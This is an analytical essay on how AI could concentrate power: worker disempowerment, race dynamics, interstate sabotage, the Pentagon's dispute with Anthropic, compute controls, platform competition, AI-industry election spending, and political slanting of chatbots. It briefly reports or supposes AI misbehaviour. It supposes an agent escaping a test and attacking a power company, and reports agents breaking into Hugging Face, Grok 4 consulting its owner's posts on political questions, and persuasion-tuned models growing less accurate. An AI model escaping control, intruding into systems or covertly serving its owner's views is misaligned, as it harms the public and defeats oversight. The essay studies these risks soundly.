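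Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies to hand decisions to AI even if their managers dislike it, because a company that insists on human decisions will be slower and more expensive than its rivals. People may also stop learning skills they expect AI to take over, which would make them easier to replace. AI systems could then be more effective than human employees at pursuing whatever companies and governments already reward, including things that are bad for people.

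Losses in one area can also make it harder to recover in another. Voters might want to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But those companies would have more money for lobbying and more influence over what voters read, and a state that depends on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to care what its citizens think. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people remain comfortable but no longer decide where society is going. In the worst one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, leaving them unable to afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues consider this a route to human extinction.

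In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) argues that owners of capital have needed skilled and unskilled workers throughout history, and that this mutual dependence supported public education and other reforms that benefited most people. Once AI and robots can do the work, he argues, elites would have an incentive to undo those reforms and little reason to pay for a basic income.

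Two other mechanisms could amplify the change. Governments that want growth and fear foreign rivals may exempt AI companies from ordinary rules, which would help those companies buy up large parts of the economy. People who see no point in competing with AI may also stop investing in their skills, causing human productivity to collapse. Carvalho notes that only the first of these mechanisms requires a few developers to stay ahead of everyone else. If he is right, breaking up the AI industry would not be enough to protect workers' bargaining power. He calls the whole scenario a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme outcome.

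### What oil states suggest

Some states already rely on income that takes few workers to produce. Political scientists call them rentier states, and the most familiar examples sell oil. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that countries that depended more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. A government with oil money can keep taxes low, which gives citizens less reason to demand a say in government spending. It can also pay for a large security force.

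Other evidence weakens the comparison. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no general tendency for oil to make a country less democratic. Many oil states were authoritarian before they found oil. Norway was already a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it remained one. Strong institutions may therefore survive when a state suddenly needs its citizens' taxes less, though Norway still taxes its citizens heavily and needs them to work.

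The Gulf monarchies also complicate the claim that being needed gives people power. Their citizens receive generous benefits and public jobs, although the state depends little on their taxes. Foreigners make up almost nine tenths of the population of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates and do most of the work, but they have far fewer rights, because employers can replace them and the state can deport them. Slave economies depended even more on their workers. Labour gives people bargaining power only if they can withhold it, which usually requires legal rights and organisation.

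Even so, an oil-rich ruler needs soldiers and officials who are willing to carry out orders, whereas AI might eventually replace many of them.

### Employment so far

In 2026, employers still need most workers. An August 2026 update by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found no widespread displacement in the United States, but it found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Employers may be using AI for tasks they used to give to beginners. That would fit the prediction that companies will invest less in human skills before AI can do the whole job, because beginners who are never hired can't become experts. But employment figures can't show whether workers have lost political influence or whether the gap will spread to older workers.

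These figures contradict the claim that mass replacement has already happened. They provide little evidence for or against the arguments of Kulveit and colleagues and of Carvalho, which concern AI that can do nearly all human work. By the time employment figures confirmed replacement on that scale, workers would have lost much of the leverage they needed to respond.

Comparative advantage is a standard reason in economics to expect people to stay employed even if AI is better at everything, but it doesn't imply that their work will pay enough to live on. AI's owners should use scarce chips where they are most valuable and leave other work to people. But if a chip can do an hour of that work for 50 cents, few employers will pay a person more than 50 cents for it.

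People can also have power without working. Pensioners do little paid work, but politicians court them because they vote. Many people own shares or houses, and a government could give every citizen a stake in AI companies while citizens still have enough power to demand it. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that votes and property rights also depend on institutions that currently need people. Pensioners keep their pensions partly because younger workers, judges and officials expect to grow old under the same rules.

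Another objection is that AI systems that reliably serve their users could warn people that they were losing influence and help them resist. This is a good reply to the fear that AI systems themselves will end up in charge, but a weaker one to Carvalho's argument, because a system that faithfully serves its owner will also help that owner bargain against everyone else.

According to Carvalho, industrialising countries responded to widespread upheaval by building welfare states to stave off socialist revolutions. On this account, they acted partly because workers could threaten the people in power. A future society might share the gains from AI out of generosity, habit or respect for the law, but few historical cases show how long those motives last without such a threat.

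## Reactive dangers from the responses of rivals and governments

Dependence on AI may take years to build up, but rivals and governments can respond to a developer's lead within weeks, and they may respond before the lead exists. Each could believe that it was only protecting itself. A competitor might skip safety tests to catch up, a rival state might sabotage a data centre, and the developer's own government might take control of its models.

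### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

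A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the team gains εse/μ. But it would have won some of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

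s = μ/(en)

If μ/(en) is more than 1, the teams take every precaution. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), which rises with the number of teams (n) and the enmity between them (e). It falls as μ, the importance of capability in the race, rises, because cutting safety then helps a team less.

The results also depend on what the teams know. With μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

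| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowing rivals' capabilities makes the race more dangerous because a leader who sees a close rival has to cut safety to stay ahead. If the leader is ahead by Δ in capability and chooses safety level s, the second team would have to lower its own safety to s − Δ to overtake, which is also what winning would be worth to it. Losing is worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The second team gives up when these values are equal, at s = Δ/e, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose and still stay ahead. At full enmity (e = 1), a leader ahead by 0.3 takes a 70% risk of disaster, while a leader ahead by 1 can be completely safe.

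Adding teams can lower the risk. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that coming second is nearly worthless. Several developers currently sell competing AI systems, and a company that releases one a month late can still find customers. But a developer or state that expects the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage has a much higher e. The fear of future concentration can therefore cause a race in an industry that is still competitive. It could also cancel the benefit of having fewer teams. If four teams merge into two and each becomes twice as afraid of losing, the product en doesn't change, and neither does the risk in the first version of the model.

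The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *ai arms race* objected that teams may need some safety to be effective. This is true of everyday reliability, since few people would buy a programming agent that deletes their files, but less true of rare catastrophic failures, which customers can't observe before they buy.

Teams in the model can't make agreements, and no regulator supervises them. If a regulator could enforce a minimum safety level of 0.9, the chance of disaster would be at most 10% no matter how many teams took part.

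As in the model, a developer's own rules can make its caution depend partly on how careful it thinks its rivals are. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to announce the change and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

### Sabotage between states

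A state losing a race could try to stop the leader rather than catch up. Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) that major powers would do this if a rival came close to dominance.

Suppose the United States is about to build AI that far surpasses people at almost everything. China may never be able to resist American demands again if the US controls the system, and may suffer along with everyone else if the US loses control of it. Both possibilities give China a strong reason to stop the project. It could recruit insiders to corrupt a training run, hack the data centre or its power supply, or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. An American government that expects this should not bid for dominance.

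Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They think the major powers are already in this position and want to make it more stable. For example, states could build data centres far from cities, agree on which projects are threatening, and allow inspections.

A state can only deter a project it can detect. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that states could miss a rival's breakthrough or mistake ordinary progress for one. False alarms could be common even with good spies. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 projects are close to a breakthrough, and spies flag 90% of those but also 10% of the others. They would flag 45 projects that are close and 95 that are not, so if a state attacked every flagged project, about two thirds of its targets would not be close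 to a breakthrough.

Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an obvious attack, but sabotage of a rival's AI project has to come before the danger is certain. The saboteur must also be willing to attack a country that may have nuclear weapons, and that country may doubt that the saboteur would do it.

A successful attack might only delay the project or drive it into secrecy. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from building nuclear weapons. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) found that the attack pushed Iraq to start a secret weapons programme, although it took a slower and more difficult technical route.

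None of this makes sabotage unlikely, because a frightened government may attack even if attacking is a bad idea. That is a good reason to reduce misunderstandings. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). (Superintelligence is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) They also agreed on a channel for AI incidents (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the talks should prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and let each side warn the other of serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

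An incident channel could be useful if, for example, an American AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company. Washington could explain that nobody had ordered the attack, although Beijing would have to decide whether to believe it. The channel would do less to ease the fear of losing the race, because none of the aims Bessent listed would let either country check what the other was building.

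Trump and Xi Jinping met on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks included this (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). He also said that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*). An unwritten promise about military decisions may reduce the risk of an accidental war. But it doesn't stop either country from getting far ahead in AI, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue would provoke sabotage.

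### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Governments may also see domestic AI developers as a threat. In 2026, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to exclude Anthropic from its supply chain after the company refused a contract term. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the facts, most of which neither side disputes.

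American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the Pentagon told the company to allow "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These two bans existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing them.

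On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Together, these threats imply that the company is both essential and a danger to national security.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some, and threatened to use the "Full Power of the Presidency" if the company didn't help with the transition. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and banned military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. Talks continued, and on 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, the Pentagon's chief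 negotiator e-mailed Amodei about new contract language, saying they were "very close".

The Pentagon's concern was reasonable, because an elected government, rather than a private company, is supposed to decide how the armed forces fight, and officers need to know that their software will work. But its written case was weak. It relied on a four-page memorandum about the risks of hidden backdoors and of Anthropic disabling Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it couldn't access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it, and the government backed away from the claim.

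Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, because Hegseth had relied on two laws:

| | Federal court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | Unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism | Lawful response to a refused contract term |
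| Effect | Blocks this designation and the wider bans | Lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own contracts |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process, though the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. The Washington court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The majority said that the definition of a risk depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a future version would refuse work the contract allowed. The majority did not disagree with the California ruling because that case concerned a narrower law. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* adds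 that the judges considered the Pentagon's failure to follow the required procedure a harmless error.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts, but the wider bans remain blocked.

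Anthropic survived the dispute. The company says it lost billions of dollars in business, yet it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A smaller supplier might not have survived the loss of business, even with a court ruling in its favor. The main effect on other companies may be that they now know how much business they can lose by refusing. In TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026), four industry groups told the appeals court that the designation threatened technology companies' ability to sell to the government.

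### From access rules to takeover

A government can gain control of AI without deciding to take over a company. In *Locked Down*, Leicht describes a ratchet in which each new danger prompts officials to impose a restriction. Developers protest and the government softens the restriction, but part of it remains.

Government intervention begins with informal requests. According to Leicht, the government stopped Anthropic from giving more organisations access to its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work, and told OpenAI to delay its GPT-5.6 models. Developers complied because they feared harsher measures or because they were also worried about the models. The order that took Claude Fable 5 off the market in June showed them what could happen if officials felt left out.

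Formal rules could come next. Leicht expects an executive order on AI and cybersecurity to make the National Security Agency a centre of power over AI, because the agency will decide which models concern national security. The government would see those models before anyone else and have about four weeks to examine them. Even if it had no legal power to forbid a release, it could ask for more time or raise a vague concern, and few developers would ignore either.

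Secrecy makes the arrangement harder to reverse. Once information about dangerous models is classified, intelligence agencies can argue that only they know enough to make decisions, and outsiders can't check whether this is true. Secrecy can also hide safety problems. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, independent researchers investigated and published what they found. An intelligence agency might also have investigated, but it would have had less reason to publish its findings.

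At the extreme, a government could use export controls and the Defense Production Act to turn a private developer into something close to a state body. This would protect people only if they could hold the government to account. The columnist Gautam Mukunda compares the ambitions of today's AI companies with the power of the British East India Company, a trading company that collected taxes in India and had an army of about 260,000, roughly twice the size of Britain's own. He notes that Britain nationalised it after the Indian uprising of 1857. Supporters of a takeover could cite this as a precedent, but it didn't give Indians control over their government. The British state took over the company's land and army and ruled India for another 90 years.

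### Controls on compute

Many proposals for making AI safer would control chips, because chips are easier to control than software or ideas. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, gives four reasons: large data centres are easy to detect, regulators can count chips, sellers can refuse to supply them, and only a few companies make the most advanced ones. A government could use these features to find out who is training large models, direct chips towards useful projects, and stop dangerous training runs.

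A strict system might require chip makers to report every sale to a registry, so that the regulator knows who has enough chips for a frontier model. Anyone planning a training run above a certain size would need a licence. The chips themselves would check for a valid licence at regular intervals and slow down or stop without one.

Whoever issues the licences can then shut down any large AI project in the country. This power could be used to stop a company from training a model that helps people make biological weapons, but a corrupt regulator could refuse a licence to a company that had criticised the president, or give unlimited licences to the president's friends. The controls would also show the government in detail who was doing what with AI. Leicht warns that a government with this much control could use the best AI to monitor everyone else's development and keep its lead.

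Sastry and colleagues support governing compute but acknowledge that it could invade privacy, slow economic growth and concentrate power in ways that make abuse more likely. They recommend exempting small-scale computing, using methods that reveal as little as possible, and reviewing the controls as technology changes. They also discuss chips that would need permission from several parties before a risky training run could start, so that no official could decide alone.

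Sharing control among several officials can block more improper requests than relying on one, while also approving more proper ones. Suppose an official would approve 10% of improper requests and 90% of proper ones. If five such officials decide independently and three must agree, they approve 0.9% of improper requests and 99.1% of proper ones. Requiring all five to agree would block almost all improper requests, but also 41% of proper ones. The benefit depends on the officials being independent. If one president can appoint and dismiss all five, they may vote together, which makes the system little better than a single official.

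### Dividing security powers

Leicht applies similar reasoning to government as a whole. He thinks the security risks are too serious for governments to leave AI alone, so he wants to divide the powers they gain among bodies that can restrain one another.

Leicht wants civilian agencies within the executive to keep a share of the work, since they are easier for Congress and the public to oversee than intelligence agencies. He also wants whistleblower protections and an investigator similar to the National Transportation Safety Board, which can demand evidence after a plane crash but can't regulate airlines. He wants Congress to pass a basic law soon, even an imperfect one, because he fears that after an AI disaster it would hurriedly give the executive more power, as it did with the PATRIOT Act after the attacks of September 2001.

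If private evaluators can test models better than the National Security Agency can, the agency will find it harder to claim that the work must happen in secret. But evaluators need access to the models, and whoever grants that access can withdraw it. The government could require a security clearance for testing, and a developer could choose an evaluator that asks fewer questions. A law guaranteeing access would help with both problems.

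Leicht admits that his proposals wouldn't stop a government determined to take control, but he thinks many officials don't want that responsibility and would gladly leave part of it to someone competent. The Anthropic dispute gives some support to the idea of dividing power. A court blocked the wider bans that the president and the defence secretary had announced, first with a preliminary injunction on 26 March, about a month after the announcement, and then in its final ruling in August. However, another court let the Pentagon achieve part of its aim under a different law.

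### Which responses depend on concentration

Developers would also race in a crowded industry. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, they usually race harder as their number grows. They race because they believe the winner will dominate, so rules that limit what a winner can do with its lead might help more than changing the number of developers.

The risk of sabotage depends more on concentration. If 20 countries had equally good AI, an attacker would gain little by destroying one project, and no single project would threaten all the others. A few enormous data centres are also easier targets than thousands of small ones. Some risk would remain even with 20 countries, because one might start to pull ahead and the others would have many more projects to watch.

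The Pentagon would probably have made the same demand of Anthropic in a less concentrated industry, since Hegseth had ordered that every AI contract include the "any lawful use" term. The number of suppliers mattered more after Anthropic refused. Hegseth told the company that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, so Anthropic could keep only its own model out of autonomous weapons. If Anthropic had been the only supplier, its refusal would have had much more effect, and the government would have had a much stronger reason to force it to comply.

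Governments mostly restrict access to AI models because of what the models can do. A model that can break into power grids is a reason for concern no matter how many companies sell it. But concentration makes access rules much easier to enforce. A single order to one company made Fable 5 unavailable worldwide. In the 1990s, by contrast, the US government failed to stop the spread of strong encryption, which anyone could copy and run on an ordinary computer. If there were hundreds of frontier developers, officials could no longer enforce the rules by contacting a few of them. They might instead restrict the supply of chips, which would still require the cooperation of only a handful of companies.

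## Proactive dangers in markets and politics

A company can use a strong position in AI to harm others on purpose without seizing power or obviously breaking the law. It can cut off a competitor that relies on its model. Its owners can pay for attacks on a politician, or change what their chatbot tells people about immigration. Companies also choose their customers, take part in politics and correct their products for ordinary reasons, so the same conduct often has an innocent explanation.

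### Refusing to supply a competitor

An AI developer often competes with the companies that buy its models. OpenAI, for example, supplies makers of programming tools and has a programming tool of its own, Codex. If a developer refuses to supply a rival tool, it loses revenue but may win some of the rival's users.

Suppose a developer earns $6 a month from each person who uses its model through a rival's tool and $20 from each person who uses its own tool. Cutting off the rival is profitable only if more than 30% (6/20) of the people using the model through the rival's tool switch to the developer's. Fewer will switch if the rival also offers equally good models from other developers, so cutting off the rival is most profitable for a developer with no close competitor.

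OpenAI's plan to end Cursor's access to its models shows how hard it is to determine the motive. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026, and OpenAI gave notice two weeks later. Access would end on 12 November, the latest date OpenAI's contract allowed, and Cursor would get no new models before then. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* gives trust as the reason. Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought it. Musk had also admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service by distilling its models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026). OpenAI added that it had to make sure customers used its forthcoming model, Astra, within those terms.

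Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", but that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of user traffic (International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*). Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor.

The cutoff never happened. On 12 November, OpenAI extended Cursor's access without saying for how long, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). On 2 December, it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the tool Grok Build. Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026) reports that the tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI said the agreement gave it stronger protections over the use of its models and their output, but neither company disclosed the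 financial terms (Reuters, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, 2026).

OpenAI would want stronger protections whether it was sincerely worried about broken terms or using the notice as a bargaining move. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports speculation that OpenAI wanted more revenue before listing its shares and that SpaceX hoped to rent data centre space to OpenAI, but nothing confirms either. Whatever the motive, the threat had limited force because most of Cursor's traffic went to other models, and programmers could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly.

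A developer can also put pressure on a customer by limiting its access without ending it. In June 2025, with less than five days' notice, Anthropic sharply cut direct access to Claude for Windsurf, another programming tool. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to save it for lasting partners. Both reasons may be true. While chips are scarce, a developer has to ration its service, which makes it hard for a customer to prove that it was punished.

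### Bundling and favouring one's own products

Large technology companies can put their AI into products that people already use. Von Thun points out that Google bundles Gemini with Search and Android, Meta bundles its Muse agent with WhatsApp and Instagram, and Microsoft bundles Copilot with Office. A bundled assistant can win customers even if it is no better than its competitors. If Copilot comes with a subscription that a customer needs anyway, a separate assistant that costs $20 a month has to be worth $20 a month more to her than Copilot.

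The AI Now Institute (2025), a research group critical of the large technology companies, objects that these companies have added AI features to office software automatically and then raised the price. In one well-documented case, Australia's competition regulator sued Microsoft in October 2025, alleging that it had told about 2.7 million subscribers to accept Copilot at a higher price or cancel, without mentioning that they could keep the old plan at the old price. The price of the personal plan rose by 45%. Microsoft apologised and offered refunds. Hiding the cheaper plan is harder to defend than raising the price, since an AI assistant costs money to run and many customers may want one.

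A company that owns a popular platform can also keep competing assistants off it. In October 2025, Meta announced that it would ban general-purpose chatbots from WhatsApp's service for businesses starting in January 2026. The ban would remove ChatGPT but not Meta's own assistant. Meta said that chatbots were straining a system it had built for companies to talk to their customers. That may be true, but Meta could have charged for heavy use or limited messages. In December, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the ban while it investigated.

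### Entering a customer's business

A developer can see how much each customer uses its model. If a legal research start-up's usage grows rapidly, for instance, the developer might conclude that the market is worth entering. It could then build a similar product and run it more cheaply, because it doesn't have to pay another company for the model.

Amazon is the clearest case of a platform accused of using its customers' data in this way. In 2020, the European Commission alleged that it used private data about independent sellers to guide its own retail business. Amazon disagreed with the Commission's conclusions but promised in 2022 to stop using such data.

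AI developers have entered their customers' markets too. Anthropic launched its programming tool Claude Code in 2025 while selling models to Cursor. But a programming assistant is an obvious product, and Anthropic didn't need anyone's private data to think of it. Programmers also gained another tool to choose from. Proving abuse would require evidence that the developer's staff had used confidential information about a customer, and outsiders seldom see that. In the copying that Musk admitted, the customer copied the supplier, since xAI trained on the output of a model it was paying to use or could query.

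### Lobbying over the rules

AI companies can also try to shape the laws they compete under. In disclosures to Congress for 2025, Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying, and OpenAI and Anthropic reported about $3 million each. Meta lobbies on many subjects besides AI, so its total overstates the difference in spending on AI lobbying.

A rule can favour large companies even if it applies equally to everyone. If compliance costs $5 million a year, a developer with revenue of $20 billion spends 0.025% of it on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million spends 25%. The large developer might therefore welcome the rule, or even ask for it.

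Critics suspected this motive in May 2023, when Sam Altman asked the US Senate to create an agency that would license the most capable AI models. He also said the rules should be lighter for small companies, which would remove much of the advantage. A month later, TIME published documents from the previous year in which OpenAI urged European officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk by default. OpenAI may have sincerely wanted strict rules for dangerous future models and light ones for GPT-3, but both positions also suited its business.

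The RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI, doesn't fit the theory that large developers use safety rules to burden small ones. It requires only the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Some of its strongest opponents are people who made their money in AI or invest in it. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that Leading the Future, the main political committee on their side, says it supports regulation but wants Congress to take the lead. Start-ups would benefit from following one national law instead of fifty state laws, and so would large developers, especially if the national law was weaker than the state laws it replaced.

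### The election in New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, the state legislator who led the campaign for the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in Manhattan in 2026. The super PAC Leading the Future set out to defeat him. Super PACs are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future (2026) reported to the Federal Election Commission that it raised $50.3 million between 15 August and 31 December 2025, spent $11.0 million and kept $39.3 million. By the end of March 2026, it had raised $75.5 million, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which compiles the official filings. Four people had given 99% of that total. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had given $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna had given $12.5 million each.

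The filings don't cover the whole network. Leading the Future told NOTUS (2026) that it and its affiliated committees and nonprofits raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Citation Needed notes that one affiliate, Build American AI, doesn't have to name its donors.

Other people with AI money came to Bores's defence and outspent his opponents. These are the figures in Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*:

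| Group | Side | Funding | Spending on the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Against Bores | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans and others | More than $8 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | For Bores | A network that Anthropic funds indirectly | More than $13 million |
| You Can Push Back | For Bores | Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic | $3.3 million |
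| DREAM NYC | For Bores | AI workers and people linked to AI safety groups | $2.5 million |

Calling this a fight between OpenAI and Anthropic is a simplification. The Brockmans gave their own money. Anthropic gave to the network behind Jobs and Democracy PAC, but its donations can't be used to influence elections, according to a Transformer headline.

Bores lost the Democratic primary in June by about 39% to 35%, but the spending may not have decided the race. The winner, Micah Lasher, was already the favourite, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg put at least $10 million behind him. Prediction markets gave Bores a 10% chance when Leading the Future entered the race and 31% the day before the vote, so the attacks may have helped him by making him famous. The two sides also used conflicting polls. In March, one from Bores's supporters put him first with 20%, while Leading the Future's gave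 him 11% (Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*). Lasher wasn't friendly to Leading the Future either. He had co-sponsored the state's AI safety bill, and in his victory speech he said he wouldn't take his cues from either AI company.

Mukunda argues that the industry gained something anyway, because every American politician now knows it will spend millions against a candidate it dislikes. By the time of the primary, Bores was the only candidate Leading the Future had opposed. The $51 million it had left in March would pay for about six campaigns of the same size. But a legislator who doesn't know whether she would be a target may decide an AI bill isn't worth the risk. Nobody can count the bills that legislators never introduce, so this effect is plausible but hard to measure.

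The donors may sincerely believe that Bores would have harmed or helped the country, and American law protects their right to spend money saying so. The split within the industry also protected him. Without it, he would have faced more than $8 million in attacks with far less help. A candidate whom both camps dislike, such as one who wants to tax AI companies heavily, couldn't count on that protection.

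### What chatbots say about politics

An owner who changes a chatbot's political answers can reach people without their noticing, whereas voters can see an election advertisement and find out who paid for it. Developers can change the answers through training or through a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before each conversation. A model with a hidden disposition to serve a particular person would have a secret loyalty, but an owner can also slant a model openly.

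The most extensive public evidence concerns xAI's chatbot, Grok. In February 2025, users found that its system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had made the change without approval. In May, Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI again blamed an unauthorised change and started publishing the prompts.

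In July, after Grok told a user that the biggest threat to Western civilisation was misinformation and disinformation, Musk called the answer idiotic and said he would fix it in the morning. The next day, a new version named low birth rates, which Musk often warns about. The New York Times put 41 political questions to different versions of Grok and found that updates by 11 July had moved more than half of the answers to the right. About a third had moved to the left, so xAI's control over the answers was very imprecise.

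Users also found that the next model, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions about subjects such as Israel and the Palestinians. xAI said that nobody had intended this, and that the model had reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and so looked for what its company might think.

Musk explains the deliberate changes by saying that Grok had absorbed left-wing bias from its sources. A developer has to decide how its model should handle political questions, and correcting a real error isn't manipulation. But the change to the birth-rate answer replaced one opinion with another that Musk held, which is hard to describe as correcting an error. It shows that an owner can change a widely used model's political answers within a day, though not that any user changed their mind as a result.

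### How persuasive AI can be

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026), a collaboration between the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford University, compared AI systems with people who are unusually good at persuading others. The AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. The donations matter because people in experiments may say they have changed their minds when they wouldn't act on it. Still, a donation is easier to obtain than a vote for a party someone dislikes.

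An earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2025, examined what makes language models persuasive. Almost 77,000 people in the UK talked to 19 models about 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual added much less. The most persuasive models filled their answers with factual claims, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. An owner who controls a model's training and instructions could therefore make it more persuasive without detailed data on each voter.

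Lin and colleagues tested whether AI could persuade voters before the 2024 American election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale of how warmly they felt about a candidate. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the shift was around 10 points. Most of those who moved would still have voted the same way.

Researchers pay participants in such experiments to discuss politics attentively. Outside the experiments, most people ask a chatbot about recipes or spreadsheets, and they can hear the other side from friends or on television. But they may also use the same chatbot every day for years and trust it more on politics because it has been right about their spreadsheets.

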